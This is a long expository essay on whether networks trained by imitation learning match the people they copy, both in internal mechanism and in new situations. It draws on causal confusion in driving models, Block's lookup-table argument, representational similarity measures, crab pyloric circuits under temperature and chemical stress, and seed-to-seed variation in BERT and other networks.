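# Does a network that imitates a person work and generalise like that person?

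## What it means for a copy to match a person

Imitation learning trains a machine to act like some agent, usually a person, from a record of what that agent did. The record might come from somebody driving a car, steering a robot arm or writing many pages. A neural network (a mathematical function made of many simple units, joined by adjustable numbers called weights) learns from the record to produce the same actions in the same situations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the idea back to 1964.

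Engineers who train a network to imitate a person mostly want it to do a job. But a network that drives like a particular driver is also a kind of copy of that driver, so we can ask whether it works inside as the driver does and whether it still acts like the driver when conditions change. Good imitation is some evidence that it does both, but much less than one would think, because of how the network is trained.

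### How a network learns to imitate

The record is a list of pairs, each a situation s (one camera frame, say) and the action a that the person took in it. The network takes in a situation and puts out a probability for every possible action, written π(a | s). Training adjusts the weights so as to make this average, the loss, as small as possible over the N recorded pairs:

L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

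If the network gave the action actually taken a probability of 0.9, that pair adds 0.11 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. The average reaches its minimum when the network's probabilities equal the person's own frequencies. Suppose a driver brakes at seven amber lights in ten and nothing in the picture distinguishes the seven. The best possible output is then 0.7. The target is the person, bad habits included, and not good driving. (One argument about language models goes further and holds that predicting a person is harder than being one.)

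The formula uses only the recorded situations and the network's probabilities for the recorded actions. It leaves out the person's reasons and any situations that nobody recorded. The usual check is to hold back some of the pairs during training and measure the loss on those. But the held-back pairs come from the training distribution, meaning the same range of situations with the same frequencies, so the check leaves out the same things.

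### Three grades of match

A copy can match a person in weaker or stronger senses. The weakest is a match on familiar situations, where the copy gives the person's outputs on fresh examples from the training distribution. A stronger one is a match on new situations, where the copy gives the person's outputs out of distribution, in cases that were very rare or absent in training. Both are behavioural matches because they concern only outputs. In an internal match, the copy reaches its outputs by steps that correspond to the person's steps. The most direct evidence of this is a match under intervention, where changing or silencing an internal part of the copy affects its behaviour in the same way that doing the corresponding thing to the person affects theirs.

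The grades of match are connected, so even someone interested only in behaviour has reason to care about how a copy works inside. If a copy goes through the same steps as the person, and those steps apply to a new situation, its outputs will match the person's there too. But matching outputs in familiar situations doesn't show that the copy goes through the same steps or that its outputs will match in new situations.

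De Haan and colleagues illustrate the failure with a driver who brakes for pedestrians in a car whose dashboard lamp lights up when the brake is on. Suppose the lamp shows whether the car was braking one frame earlier, and a record of 1,000 frames contains 10 separate braking episodes of 20 frames each. A copy that ignores the road and brakes exactly when the lamp is lit fails to brake on the first frame of each episode, because the lamp is still dark. It also brakes on the first frame after each episode, when the driver doesn't, because the lamp is still lit. It makes 20 errors in all, so it agrees with the driver on 98% of frames.

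When the lamp is covered, the copy never brakes, so it misses all 200 braking frames. It still agrees with the driver on 80% of frames because the driver isn't braking in most of them, so a high agreement rate can hide this failure. The copy does no better on the road with the lamp uncovered. There, the lamp lights only when the copy itself brakes, and the copy starts out not braking, so the lamp never comes on.

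A copy that does look for pedestrians might get 30 of the 1,000 frames wrong, perhaps because people in dark coats are hard to see, and so score 97%. It would match the record less well than the copy that follows the lamp, but it would do far better with the lamp covered. A network that detected pedestrians perfectly would score higher than one that follows the lamp. But once a network follows the lamp, only 20 frames in 1,000 still produce large errors, and only those frames push it towards looking for pedestrians.

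In some experiments, networks that predicted a demonstrator's actions better performed the task worse. De Haan and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Pong from demonstrations, once with the previous action printed in a corner of the screen and once without. The networks that saw the previous action were better at predicting demonstrations held back from training, but they played worse. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Dequan Wang and colleagues on driving in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When driving, however, it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and covered about half the distance.

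Some researchers dispute this diagnosis. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, mention earlier work that denies any causal confusion and blames feedback instead. On that account, the copy's own actions lead it into situations the demonstrator never met, where its errors accumulate. The disagreement matters little here, because on either account a good score on familiar situations hides the fault. Guo and colleagues call the whole family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". The robot tests in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) include a task of packing a fast-food order. Every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one of them first. When the testers varied the scene, the robots' networks lost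 track of which steps were complete.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that, in general, no observer can work out from the record alone what a person would do next. In its medical example, a system chooses between two treatments for patients of five hidden kinds, all equally common. Two kinds have good blood pressure and three do not. The system knows exactly how often each treatment works on patients as they come. Then a second drug arrives that gives everybody good blood pressure, and the observer has to predict which treatment the system will now prefer.

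Two different models of the world fit every earlier observation perfectly. Under one, the first treatment now works for 20% of patients and the second for 80%, while under the other the figures are 80% and 40%. The record fits both because it contains no case of the three remaining kinds with good blood pressure. Someone who had watched the system for years could not tell which model it was using, and a network trained on its choices has no more information than that observer.

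Bellot and colleagues use an agent's past behaviour to derive bounds on what it might do under a new condition. The more common that condition was in the old record, the more choices an observer can rule out. The bounds assume a competent agent that maximises expected benefit according to its own model of the world. People are less orderly than that, so the limits on copying them are presumably at least as strict.

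### The lookup table, and what "the same inside" could mean

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that matching a person in every possible situation would not settle how a copy works. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party replies sensibly. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores the list. Each time the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one and prints the next line. Its replies make sense for the whole hour, but all it does is search the list. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it shows belongs to the programmers.

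The obvious objection is that the list of conversations would be too long to exist. Block calculates that with 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and 100 sentences an hour, it would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he needs only a logical possibility, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. That is a fair way to argue against a definition. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes even this, and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

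The objection that a lookup table would be too large matters more for real copies than it did for Block's argument. No network can store a separate answer for every situation, so it must use the same steps in many of them. This rules out a pure lookup table, but the shared steps may still differ from the person's, as the lamp example shows.

Intervening on two systems with identical outputs can show that they break in different ways. Deleting one stored line from the table spoils only one conversation, whereas making a person forget her sister's name changes every conversation that touches on the sister.

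Block accepted that a being can be intelligent without reasoning as humans do; his imagined Martians reason by different steps from ours and are no less intelligent. A network that differs internally from the person it imitates may therefore still be very capable, but it is a less faithful copy.

A network that imitates a person isn't expected to contain living cells, but its steps might still need to resemble the person's in other ways. The standard way to separate these kinds of likeness comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982), which describes any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and the steps it takes from input to output. The implementation level covers the physical material that carries out those steps.

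Two drivers might both brake when a collision with a pedestrian is three seconds away. One divides the judged distance to the pedestrian by the car's speed, while the other divides the size of the pedestrian's image by the rate at which it grows. Both get the seconds remaining, so they agree at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. They would behave differently if the obstacle were a balloon that swelled as the car approached, which would fool only the second driver. The claim that a network works inside as a person does is best read at the algorithmic level, where it is neither trivially false nor just a restatement of the behaviour. For nerve circuits, it also makes sense to ask about implementation.

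*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) places models on a continuum. At one end, a model shares only inputs and outputs with its original, and at the other, it meets every constraint and so is the original built again. Useful models lie in between, and to claim an internal match honestly, one has to state where the model lies. The paper uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring the same mechanism from the same output.

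### What could make a match carry over

A copy that matches a person in familiar situations may also match them in new ones, but something besides the familiar match must explain why. There are three plausible explanations.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. It can make a network less like a person, because a network tends to learn easier regularities first, such as a lamp that is always a bright spot in the same place, rather than a pedestrian whose shape keeps changing. It can also make the two more alike. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, which are simple enough to write down every solution to a task. The solutions that best tolerate small random changes to the weights all represent the inputs with the same pattern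 of similarities, which is determined by the task. A brain with noisy connections and a network whose training favours small weights might therefore arrive at similar representations without either copying the other. Neither tolerance of noise in the inputs nor success on unseen data had this effect. At least in these networks, then, even matching behaviour in new situations does not show whether two systems work the same way internally.

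Rich data is the second candidate, and its variety matters more than its quantity. The copy would learn more about lamps from one afternoon of driving with a broken one than from a thousand more hours with a working one. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes the same point about robots, that more data weakens a shortcut only when it adds the relevant variation. De Haan and colleagues create the variation deliberately. They train a single network to act on any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset is right. To do this, they either ask the demonstrator about situations where versions of the network using different subsets disagree, or let those versions act and count the rewards. On two simple simulated control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes of the demonstrator's actions. The method needs inputs that are divided into meaningful parts, such as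 "lamp" and "pedestrian", and raw images are not divided that way.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which chooses nearly optimally under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model's errors shrink in proportion as the agent's choices approach the optimum. But the theorem supports only limited conclusions about a copy. It requires great variety, since the set consists of every probabilistic mixture of changes to the separate variables. The proof covers only decisions that do not themselves alter the environment, which excludes braking. It also reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices, so it shows what the agent has learned about the road, but not whether the agent follows the same steps as the driver when using that knowledge.

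The remaining remedy is a shared body or task. If the copy sees only what the driver sees, reacts no faster and has the same heavy car to stop, it cannot use many of the solutions that would fit the record. In de Haan and colleagues' illustration, masking the dashboard fixes the fault. The driver was never using the lamp, so removing it brings the copy's inputs closer to the ones that matter to the driver. This is probably the easiest of the three remedies, but it requires knowing beforehand what the person attends to.

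### Three ways to measure an internal match

Researchers who can record from both systems show them the same n situations and put the activity in two tables. Table X holds the person's or animal's activity, with a row for each situation and a column for each recorded cell. Table Y holds the network's activity, with the same rows and a column for each unit. The researchers then subtract each column's average from every entry in that column.

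The commonest measurement fits each column of X as a weighted sum of the columns of Y and reports the fraction of the variation that the fit captures:

R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Here B holds the best weights and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. An R² of 1 means that weighted sums of the network's units reproduce the recorded activity exactly. If the network has as many independent units as there are situations, the fit is perfect whatever the cells were doing, so a careful researcher fits the weights on some situations and scores them on others. Even then, a high R² shows only that a weighted sum can extract the information from the network, not that the network uses it.

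Representational similarity works differently. For each system separately, one tabulates how alike the activity is for every pair of situations, and then one compares the two tables. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommend a version called linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The CKA score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if the activity is rotated (which includes any renumbering of the units) or scaled overall, but it depends on which features account for most of the activity. To test it, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of identical design from different random starts, then matched each layer of one network to the most similar layer of another. They found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with CKA and 45.4% with regression.

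Neither score shows which activity drives behaviour. For example, the driver could face four situations, with a pedestrian present or absent and the lamp on or off. In this example, the driver's recorded cells respond only to the pedestrian, and silencing them stops the driver from braking. Two networks each have one unit for the pedestrian and one for the lamp. In network A, the pedestrian unit responds three times as strongly as the lamp unit, but the brake is wired to the lamp unit. In network B, the strengths are reversed and the brake is wired to the pedestrian unit.

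| | R² | CKA | Effect of silencing the pedestrian unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 0.99 | none |
| Network B | 1 | 0.11 | braking stops, as in the driver |

R² cannot tell the two apart, and CKA prefers the wrong one.

Comparing two networks' internal activity is an unreliable way to tell whether they compute the same function. Braun and colleagues point out that multiplying a hidden layer's activity by any invertible matrix, and having the next layer undo it, changes the internal activity but leaves every output the same. They rearranged one network's hidden activity into the outline of an elephant without altering what it computed. When they compared networks by R², the result depended mostly on whether the hidden layers also carried information irrelevant to the task, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

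*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested the scores where the right answer was known. The study used artificial image networks in place of the brain and checked whether the scores identified the matching design among six candidates. CKA always did, though sometimes by a small margin. Regression (scored by correlation in this study, not by R²) usually did, but for several layers a wrong design scored highest. In one case, a design with feedback connections scored highest when the target network had none, a difference neuroscientists would want to detect. The scores are therefore useful for ruling out poor candidates, but much less useful for confirming a favoured one.

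Interventions can test what the scores don't measure. In a network, researchers can set a unit to zero, or give it the value it would have had in another situation, and see how the output changes. In an animal, they can silence cells with drugs, cold or light. Braun and colleagues used a similar approach when they disturbed the weights of image networks that compute exactly the same function. Networks with superfluous units, or with some connections scaled up and others scaled down to compensate, lost accuracy faster than the compact originals, although no test of their undisturbed outputs could have distinguished them.

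Interventions can also mislead. When one part of a system is silenced, a backup may take over, making the silenced part look unimportant. Forcing a part to take a particular value may put the system in a state it never enters by itself, where its behaviour reveals little about how it normally works. Comparing a network with a person also requires first deciding which parts correspond, often using the same similarity scores that the intervention was meant to check. Interventions on people are also much more limited than those on animals or artificial networks, since nobody may switch off chosen cells in a healthy driver to see whether he still brakes.

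## Crab nerve circuits that produce the same rhythm in different ways

A cluster of 26 nerve cells, the stomatogastric ganglion, controls the movements of a crab's stomach. These cells were not trained to imitate anything, but each crab has its own version of the circuit and the versions produce nearly the same rhythm, so biologists can examine how similar circuits with matching behaviour are inside. They can also do experiments that they could not do on a human driver, such as heating the circuits, bathing them in acid or cutting them off from the rest of the nervous system.

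### A rhythm in three phases

About a third of the cells produce the pyloric rhythm, which drives the part of the stomach that filters food. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* describes the mechanism. One anterior burster cell (AB) and two pyloric dilator cells (PD) form a pacemaker, and electrical connections make them fire together in bursts. Each burst inhibits the single lateral pyloric cell (LP) and the roughly five pyloric cells (PY). When the inhibition ends, these cells rebound and fire, LP first because it recovers faster. The sequence PD, LP, PY repeats about once a second.

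The circuit suits experiments because it has few cells and a biologist can find the same ones in every crab. It keeps producing its rhythm in a dish of salt water, sometimes for weeks. Electrodes on the nerves that lead to the stomach muscles record the bursts of firing that would move those muscles in an intact crab. To compare crabs whose rhythms run at different speeds, researchers use phase, the fraction of a cycle that has passed when a cell starts or stops firing.

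### Twenty million simulated circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely such a circuit has to be tuned. They simulated it with three model cells, one each for the pacemaker, LP and PY, and seven inhibitory connections. They described the circuit by its cells' conductances and its connections' strengths. A cell's conductances measure how readily current flows through each type of channel in its membrane. A connection's strength is the largest conductance it can open in the receiving cell.

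Prinz and colleagues used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which gives 150 combinations of cells. Four of the connections each had five possible strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, and the three connections onto PY each had six. That makes 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 sets of strengths, which multiplied by the 150 combinations of cells gives 20,250,000 circuits.

About 20% of the 20 million simulated circuits fired in the right order. A stricter test used recordings from 99 lobsters, which have a very similar circuit. To pass, a simulated circuit had to fall within two standard deviations of the lobster average on 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In total, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2%. They included all 150 combinations of cells, even though one version of the pacemaker had four times the sodium conductance of another.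 Among the circuits that passed, six of the seven connections appeared at every strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in the animal.

The rhythms that passed still differed somewhat, which might have explained the spread in connection strengths. So Prinz and colleagues picked one slow, one medium and one fast circuit, and for each collected all the circuits that came within 10% of it on all 15 features. In these groups of 207, 633 and 534 circuits, most of the connections still covered the whole range of strengths. Even a precisely measured rhythm therefore reveals little about most individual parameters. But the parameters are not arbitrary, since nearly 98% of the circuits failed the strict test, and a set of strengths that worked with some cells failed with others.

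*Optimization and variability can coexist* offers an explanation of how so many settings can work. It treats a three-cell circuit with 20 parameters and measures performance by how close the rhythm comes to target timings. Near a good setting, the loss of performance is approximately

½ Σ λᵢ dᵢ²

where dᵢ is how far the circuit moves along the i-th combination of parameters and λᵢ is how sensitive the rhythm is to that combination. The sensitivities turn out to be spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, so some are many times larger than others. If one is 10,000 times another, the circuit can move 100 times as far along the second for the same loss. Parameters can then vary widely so long as they vary together in the right way.

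Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, criticised drawing conclusions about real nervous systems from Prinz's simulations, including the use of a database of models to do so. A newer study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, used a different kind of model and also found that parameters could vary widely. Among circuits with closely similar rhythms, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range. But these circuits were also simulated. Prinz and colleagues also tested each circuit under only one condition, and they point out that a real circuit must keep working while natural chemicals alter its cells and connections. That requirement could rule out many of their solutions.

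### What differs between real crabs

Measurements in animals address part of the criticism. Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009) recorded the rhythms of 69 crabs. Cycle length ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but the phases hardly differed. Even the most variable phase had a standard deviation of 5% of a cycle.

In smaller groups of these crabs, the researchers also measured properties of the circuit that produces the rhythm. The strengths of the two pacemaker connections onto LP had standard deviations of 33% and 41% of their means. A current in LP that one of the crab's hormones switches on varied almost sixfold. The cells also differed in their levels of messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for building their channels.

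Every crab has two PD cells. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* shows that the two cells in one animal contain nearly the same amount of messenger RNA for one channel, while the amount differs three- to fourfold between animals, so measurement error cannot account for most of the difference between animals.

Some of the variation may not matter. For example, doubling a connection that is already strong enough to silence a cell may change nothing. But some of it looks like compensation. Goaillard and colleagues found that crabs with a strong AB connection onto LP tended to have a weak PD connection, so the total inhibition varied much less than either part. They also found that a strong PD connection, which delays LP, tended to go with a large hormone-driven current, which ought to make LP fire earlier. They acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that the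 circuit needs them, since the correlations could be by-products of the way cells make channels.

### Heat, acid and potassium

Temperature changes the rate of every process in a nerve cell, but not equally. The factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C is called its Q10. Suppose two processes balance each other at 11°C and have Q10s of 2 and 3. By 21°C the second will have sped up 1.5 times as much as the first, and by 31°C 2.25 times as much. Crabs that reach the same balance with different parameters should therefore lose it at different temperatures and in different ways.

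In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) tested how temperature affects the rhythm in 32 crabs. They kept the animals at 7, 11 or 19°C for at least three weeks, then removed the stomach's nervous system and warmed it from 7 to 31°C in steps of four degrees. Up to 23°C, the circuits behaved alike whatever temperature the crabs had lived at. Their rhythm became about four times as fast, while the phases stayed almost constant.

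Above 23°C the circuits began to fail in different ways. In some preparations the LP neuron fell silent while the PD and PY neurons kept bursting. In others PD and LP stopped and PY fired continuously, or the normal rhythm came and went. Some circuits stopped completely, and a few still kept a good rhythm at 31°C. Circuits from crabs that had lived in cold water failed at lower temperatures, so the crabs' history had changed their circuits, though the difference was barely visible in the normal rhythm.

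Tang and colleagues used only preparations that recovered on cooling, so these failures were not permanent damage. They were not merely random either, because one circuit failed in almost the same way when it was heated to 31°C a second time. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, traced some of the variety in how circuits failed to the pacemaker. When they isolated it with drugs and heated it above 23°C, it sped up in some preparations, slowed down in others and stopped in many.

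Rinberg and colleagues give the crabs' natural range as 8 to 24°C, which is nearly the range in which the circuits agree. This range is the closest thing the circuits have to a training distribution, because each one has had to keep a crab fed in those conditions and none has had to work at 31°C. The limit varies between crabs. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that Mara Rue, a graduate student in Eve Marder's laboratory, found crab cells that still fired rhythmically at 40°C, the highest temperature her equipment could reach. Other laboratories see the same broad pattern in other species. In ten Asian shore crabs, *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports that the rhythm stayed regular over a span of about 30°C and broke down at both the cold and hot ends.

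Tang and colleagues didn't measure the conductances of the crabs they heated, so they inferred from the different ways the circuits failed that their parameters differed. Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) came closer to a direct demonstration in a sea slug. Small differences between animals' swimming circuits didn't affect normal swimming, but they made some animals more vulnerable than others to an injury.

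*Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* describes an experiment that recorded the stomach and heart rhythms while changing the pH of the salt water in steps, from its normal 7.8 down to 5.5 or up to 10.4. In *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) combined changes in pH with heat. They warmed circuits in normal, acid and alkaline water, two degrees at a time, until the rhythm broke down. The three groups looked much the same until close to the breakdown, but it happened at a lower temperature in both acid and alkaline water. So a circuit can behave normally even when it has already lost some of its ability to tolerate further stress.

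Extra potassium makes nerve cells more excitable at first, but too much can silence them. In *Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit*, Rue, Alonso and Marder (2022) raised potassium to two and a half times its normal level on three occasions. The cells first went quiet, then began to burst again while potassium was still high. Hours after potassium returned to normal, they still withstood a new dose better than before. Their activity at normal potassium had not changed, so the lasting change in the circuit showed only under stress.

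In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) cut recordings from 426 crabs into 20-second pieces and used an algorithm to place similar pieces close together on a single map. The map covered all three stresses, with data from 414 animals for temperature, 20 for potassium and only six for pH. All three stresses made the regular rhythm less common. Strong alkali never silenced a circuit, and the first abnormality was always that LP weakened or skipped beats. Strong acid and high potassium could silence circuits, and the rhythm's timing became steadily more erratic before it broke down. Under heat, the rhythm broke down without its timing first becoming more erratic.

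Some of the variety may come from the experimental procedure. About a fifth of the recordings under normal conditions showed an irregular rhythm, and this was more common when electrodes had pierced the cells. Any single odd failure may therefore be a result of the procedure, though this would hardly explain why cold-water crabs fail sooner.

Matching rhythms in a dish also don't guarantee matching behaviour in the animal. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* (Kushinsky, Morozova and Marder, 2019) reports pyloric rhythms from 0.2 to 1.6 cycles a second in 49 living crabs. In many of them, the rhythm slowed from time to time without any change in temperature. *Compensation of the effects of temperature on a motor system* (Jacquerie, DiMartino and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of the nerve and the muscle together. As the preparation warmed, the nerve kept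 its rhythm and the muscle still responded electrically, but the muscle's contractions declined, a change in behaviour that recording only the nerve would have missed.

### Cutting the descending nerve

In the intact animal, other ganglia send signals to the stomach circuit along a single nerve. These signals release modulators, chemicals that alter the cells' conductances and the strength of their connections. Cutting the nerve makes the circuit free-running, meaning that only its own activity drives it. Isolated human brain tissue can be in a similar state.

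Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, cut or blocked the nerve in 115 preparations. Half an hour later, the rhythm had slowed from an average of 1.2 to 0.52 cycles a second, but it had stopped in only nine preparations, fewer than many biologists had expected. Hamood and colleagues suggest that earlier papers gave a false impression by using weak preparations to illustrate the effects of modulators, because the effects are easier to see in them.

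Cutting the nerve also made the phases depend strongly on the circuit's speed, whereas before the cut they were nearly the same in fast and slow circuits. In the larger collection of Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues, which includes 141 preparations with the nerve cut, the regular rhythm became about 31 percentage points less likely after the cut. Some circuits kept the regular rhythm, while others switched between several irregular patterns. The sea temperature where the crabs came from did not predict how their circuits would respond. Among circuits that stayed regular, the rhythm after the cut was slow and, if anything, more uniform than before.

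Studies disagree on whether the rhythm recovers. Hamood and colleagues followed 19 cut preparations for days and found that most kept a slow rhythm of their own, some with silent spells. One ran fast for many hours, but as a group they didn't return to normal. In *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal of neuromodulators*, More-Potdar and Golowasch (2023) report that six preparations did recover. The phases and speed fell within eight hours and had recovered by 24. In their main example, the speed returned to about 75% of its old value and the phases to at least 90%. The circuits also regained their tolerance of temperature changes.

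Six preparations is a small sample, but the results agree with several older reports. Hamood and colleagues warn that wild-caught crabs may differ from year to year, so both findings could be correct for the animals tested. If so, circuits with the same normal rhythm differ even in whether they can restore it.

Modulators may be part of the reason different crabs produce similar rhythms. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that moderate doses of several modulators together made the rhythms of different crabs more similar. The proposed explanation is that any one modulator acts strongly on a cell in some crabs and weakly in others, and a mixture evens out these differences. If so, some of the similarity comes from the modulators the circuits receive, and cutting the nerve removes that input.

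### Different settings or a different design?

These circuits all have the same cell types and the same wiring, and largely differ only in their parameters. In every crab, the pacemaker bursts and inhibits the other cells, which then rebound in a fixed order. In Marr's terms, the crabs share an algorithm and differ in its implementation. They show that circuits with different parameters can behave the same way in ordinary conditions and that extreme conditions can expose the difference, but they don't show that circuits with different algorithms can behave the same way.

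The line between settings and design is not sharp, though. Some of the successful circuits in Prinz's simulations had connections set to zero strength, so they lacked wiring that others had, although Prinz and colleagues point out that some of these might have failed with less regular cells. Changing the settings can also change the mechanism. Two cells that inhibit each other may take turns because the active one stops firing and releases its partner, or because the silent one recovers enough to fire despite the inhibition. The conductances determine which of these happens, and warming disrupts the first mechanism more easily than the second.

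Even if the objection is right, it gives little assurance that a copy will stay faithful. The crabs' circuits used the same steps but still behaved differently above 23°C, because with some settings the steps could no longer run. Their agreement at lower temperatures came after a long history of evolution and adjustment, in which a crab whose circuit failed would have gone hungry. A network that learns from a record of someone's actions has neither that history nor the person's cells and wiring, and even artificial networks with equal scores can differ in more than their settings.

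## Artificial networks trained to the same behaviour

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network, retrain it as often as they like and test it on any input, so they can compare two networks far more thoroughly than they can compare two crabs. Most of the networks they have compared learned from the same examples or from each other, not from a particular person. But some of these networks match each other more closely than a network trained to imitate a person is ever likely to match that person.

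### One hundred runs of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same task. Using pairs of sentences labelled by people, the network learned to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same version of BERT, which had already learned a good deal about English from other text. The runs differed only in their random seed, a number that determined the order of the training examples and the starting weights of one small added layer.

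Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentence pairs of the same kind. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs labelled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the runs relied on a shortcut, answering "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. For example, "The lawyer visited the doctor" doesn't imply "The doctor visited the lawyer", though it contains all the same words. On sentences like these, with subject and object swapped, the runs scored from 0% to 66.2%, averaging 19%, while guessing would have scored 50%. When the first sentence also contained a phrase such as "behind the manager", scores ranged from 4% to 76%.

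The runs agreed on some kinds of unfamiliar sentence. Nearly all did well where the shortcut gives the right answer, and nearly all failed on swaps involving a passive sentence, where the best score was 4%. They varied most on a few kinds of sentence for which the training examples gave little reason to prefer the correct rule to the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues think that many different sets of weights fit the training examples equally well, and that accidents such as the order of the examples determine which set a run reaches. They contrast this with children, who hear very different sentences and still arrive at much the same grammar. Somebody who trained 100 networks to copy one English speaker might therefore be unable to tell from the ordinary test which of them understood who had visited whom.

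The runs also differ in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the runs that coped with the swapped sentences and the runs that relied on the shortcut in separate regions of low loss. The weights of one run can be gradually changed into those of another while the loss stays low, but only if both runs are in the same region.

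Newer networks larger than BERT show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six runs of a language model adapted to transcribe speech. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the kind used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from outside the training distribution. All six runs started from the same weights and differed only in the order of the data and the random silencing of units during training. Three runs of a model about four times as large differed by up to 0.06 points on familiar recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice. The smaller spread on Common Voice is not good evidence that size helps, because fewer runs tend to give a narrower spread.

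Ordinary language models with nearly the same loss can also make different predictions. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across seeds, whether the seed changed the starting weights, the order of the data or both. Yet combining several such models improved their predictions, so they cannot all have predicted the same thing.

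Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-word probabilities differ between language models trained the same way from different random seeds. All the models start close to guessing. Their predictions quickly become alike, then quickly move apart. In all but the smaller models, they then slowly become more alike again, and this happens faster in larger models. The models also agreed more on common words, which appear most often in training, and on grammatical words like "the" than on rare words and words with more content.

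### Learning the same things in a different order

Two networks can differ because of their training history as well as by chance. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image networks that began with identical weights. One network in each pair learned to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then received exactly the same sequence of examples of all ten digits.

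Mutlu counted a pair of networks as matched once both reached 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched. To measure how much the networks' internal representations still differed, Mutlu subtracted the average CKA similarity of two layers from 1, so that 0 means perfect agreement. In the matched pairs, this difference averaged 0.139 and was never below 0.103. The two networks in a pair also gave different answers on about 3% of the images.

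The 3% disagreement is large given how few mistakes these networks make. At the end of the shared training, the networks with one history got an average of 1.4% of the test images wrong, and those with the other history 1.5%. If the two networks in a pair had never got the same image wrong, they would have disagreed on 2.9% of images, and they actually disagreed on 2.7%. Provided that Mutlu measured errors and disagreements on the same images, the two networks made about the same number of mistakes but had hardly any in common.

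The internal difference persisted with more shared training, measuring 0.190 at the end in five pairs that Mutlu trained for five times as long. It also appeared in five pairs that learned all ten digits in both early stages, upright in one stage and turned on their side in the other, so it doesn't depend on learning some digits before others. But neither network had lost anything essential. When Mutlu froze both networks and trained a simple new classifier on the activity of one hidden layer in each, the two did equally well with 500 labelled images per digit. With only 50 per digit, networks with one of the training histories did better by about half a percentage point.

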